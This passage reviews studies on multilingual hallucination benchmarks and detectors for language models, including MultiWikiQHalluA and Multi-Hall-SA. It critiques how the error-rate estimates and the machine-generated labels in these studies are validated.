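Obaid ul Islam and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate how often models make errors, not to rank detectors. Their estimate multiplies the share of tokens that the detector flags by its precision and divides by its recall. Estimates based on human marks and on GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.83 across three models and five languages, which they take as support for using GPT-4's marks in the other 25 languages. But both estimates start from the same flagged tokens, so some correlation is guaranteed. The result offers little support for using GPT-4's marks to measure how good a detector is.

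Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, extended the method to 215 languages with MultiWikiQHalluA. GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers as false ones, usually by subtly changing facts, dates or numbers. Thoresen and Smart then trained detectors for 30 European languages and reported accuracy for two, Danish and German. The detectors labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in each, but GPT-5-mini had also produced the test labels.

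Using these detectors, Thoresen and Smart estimated that the smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, made at least one error in 60% of its Icelandic answers and 7% of its English ones. They counted statements that the supplied text didn't support as errors, so these rates don't measure stored knowledge. They also caution that the Icelandic detector may raise too many false alarms. Models tend to split Icelandic words into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to raise one. If it wrongly flagged 2% of tokens at random, it would flag about 10% of correct five-token answers and 18% of correct ten-token answers. Without human labels in Icelandic, nobody can tell how many of the flagged answers contain real errors.

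In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) took statements in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho from South African government websites and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change one detail in each, such as a date or the name of a department. For each of the four African languages, two native speakers checked 500 pairs of English and translated statements. Both found a fault in 158 of the 2,000 pairs, and they disagreed on another 37. The share that both found faulty ranged from 6.2% in isiZulu to 9.6% in Sepedi.

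On average, the four models tested as detectors scored 8.5 F1 points lower in isiXhosa than in English and 16.1 points lower in Sepedi. Faulty pairs probably explain only part of the Sepedi gap, because there are too few of them and some have the correct true/false label despite another fault. The labels are therefore good enough to show that these models are worse at recognizing false statements in Sepedi than in English. They are weaker evidence about the models' own errors, which often combine several mistakes instead of changing a single detail, as Ralethe and Buys point out.
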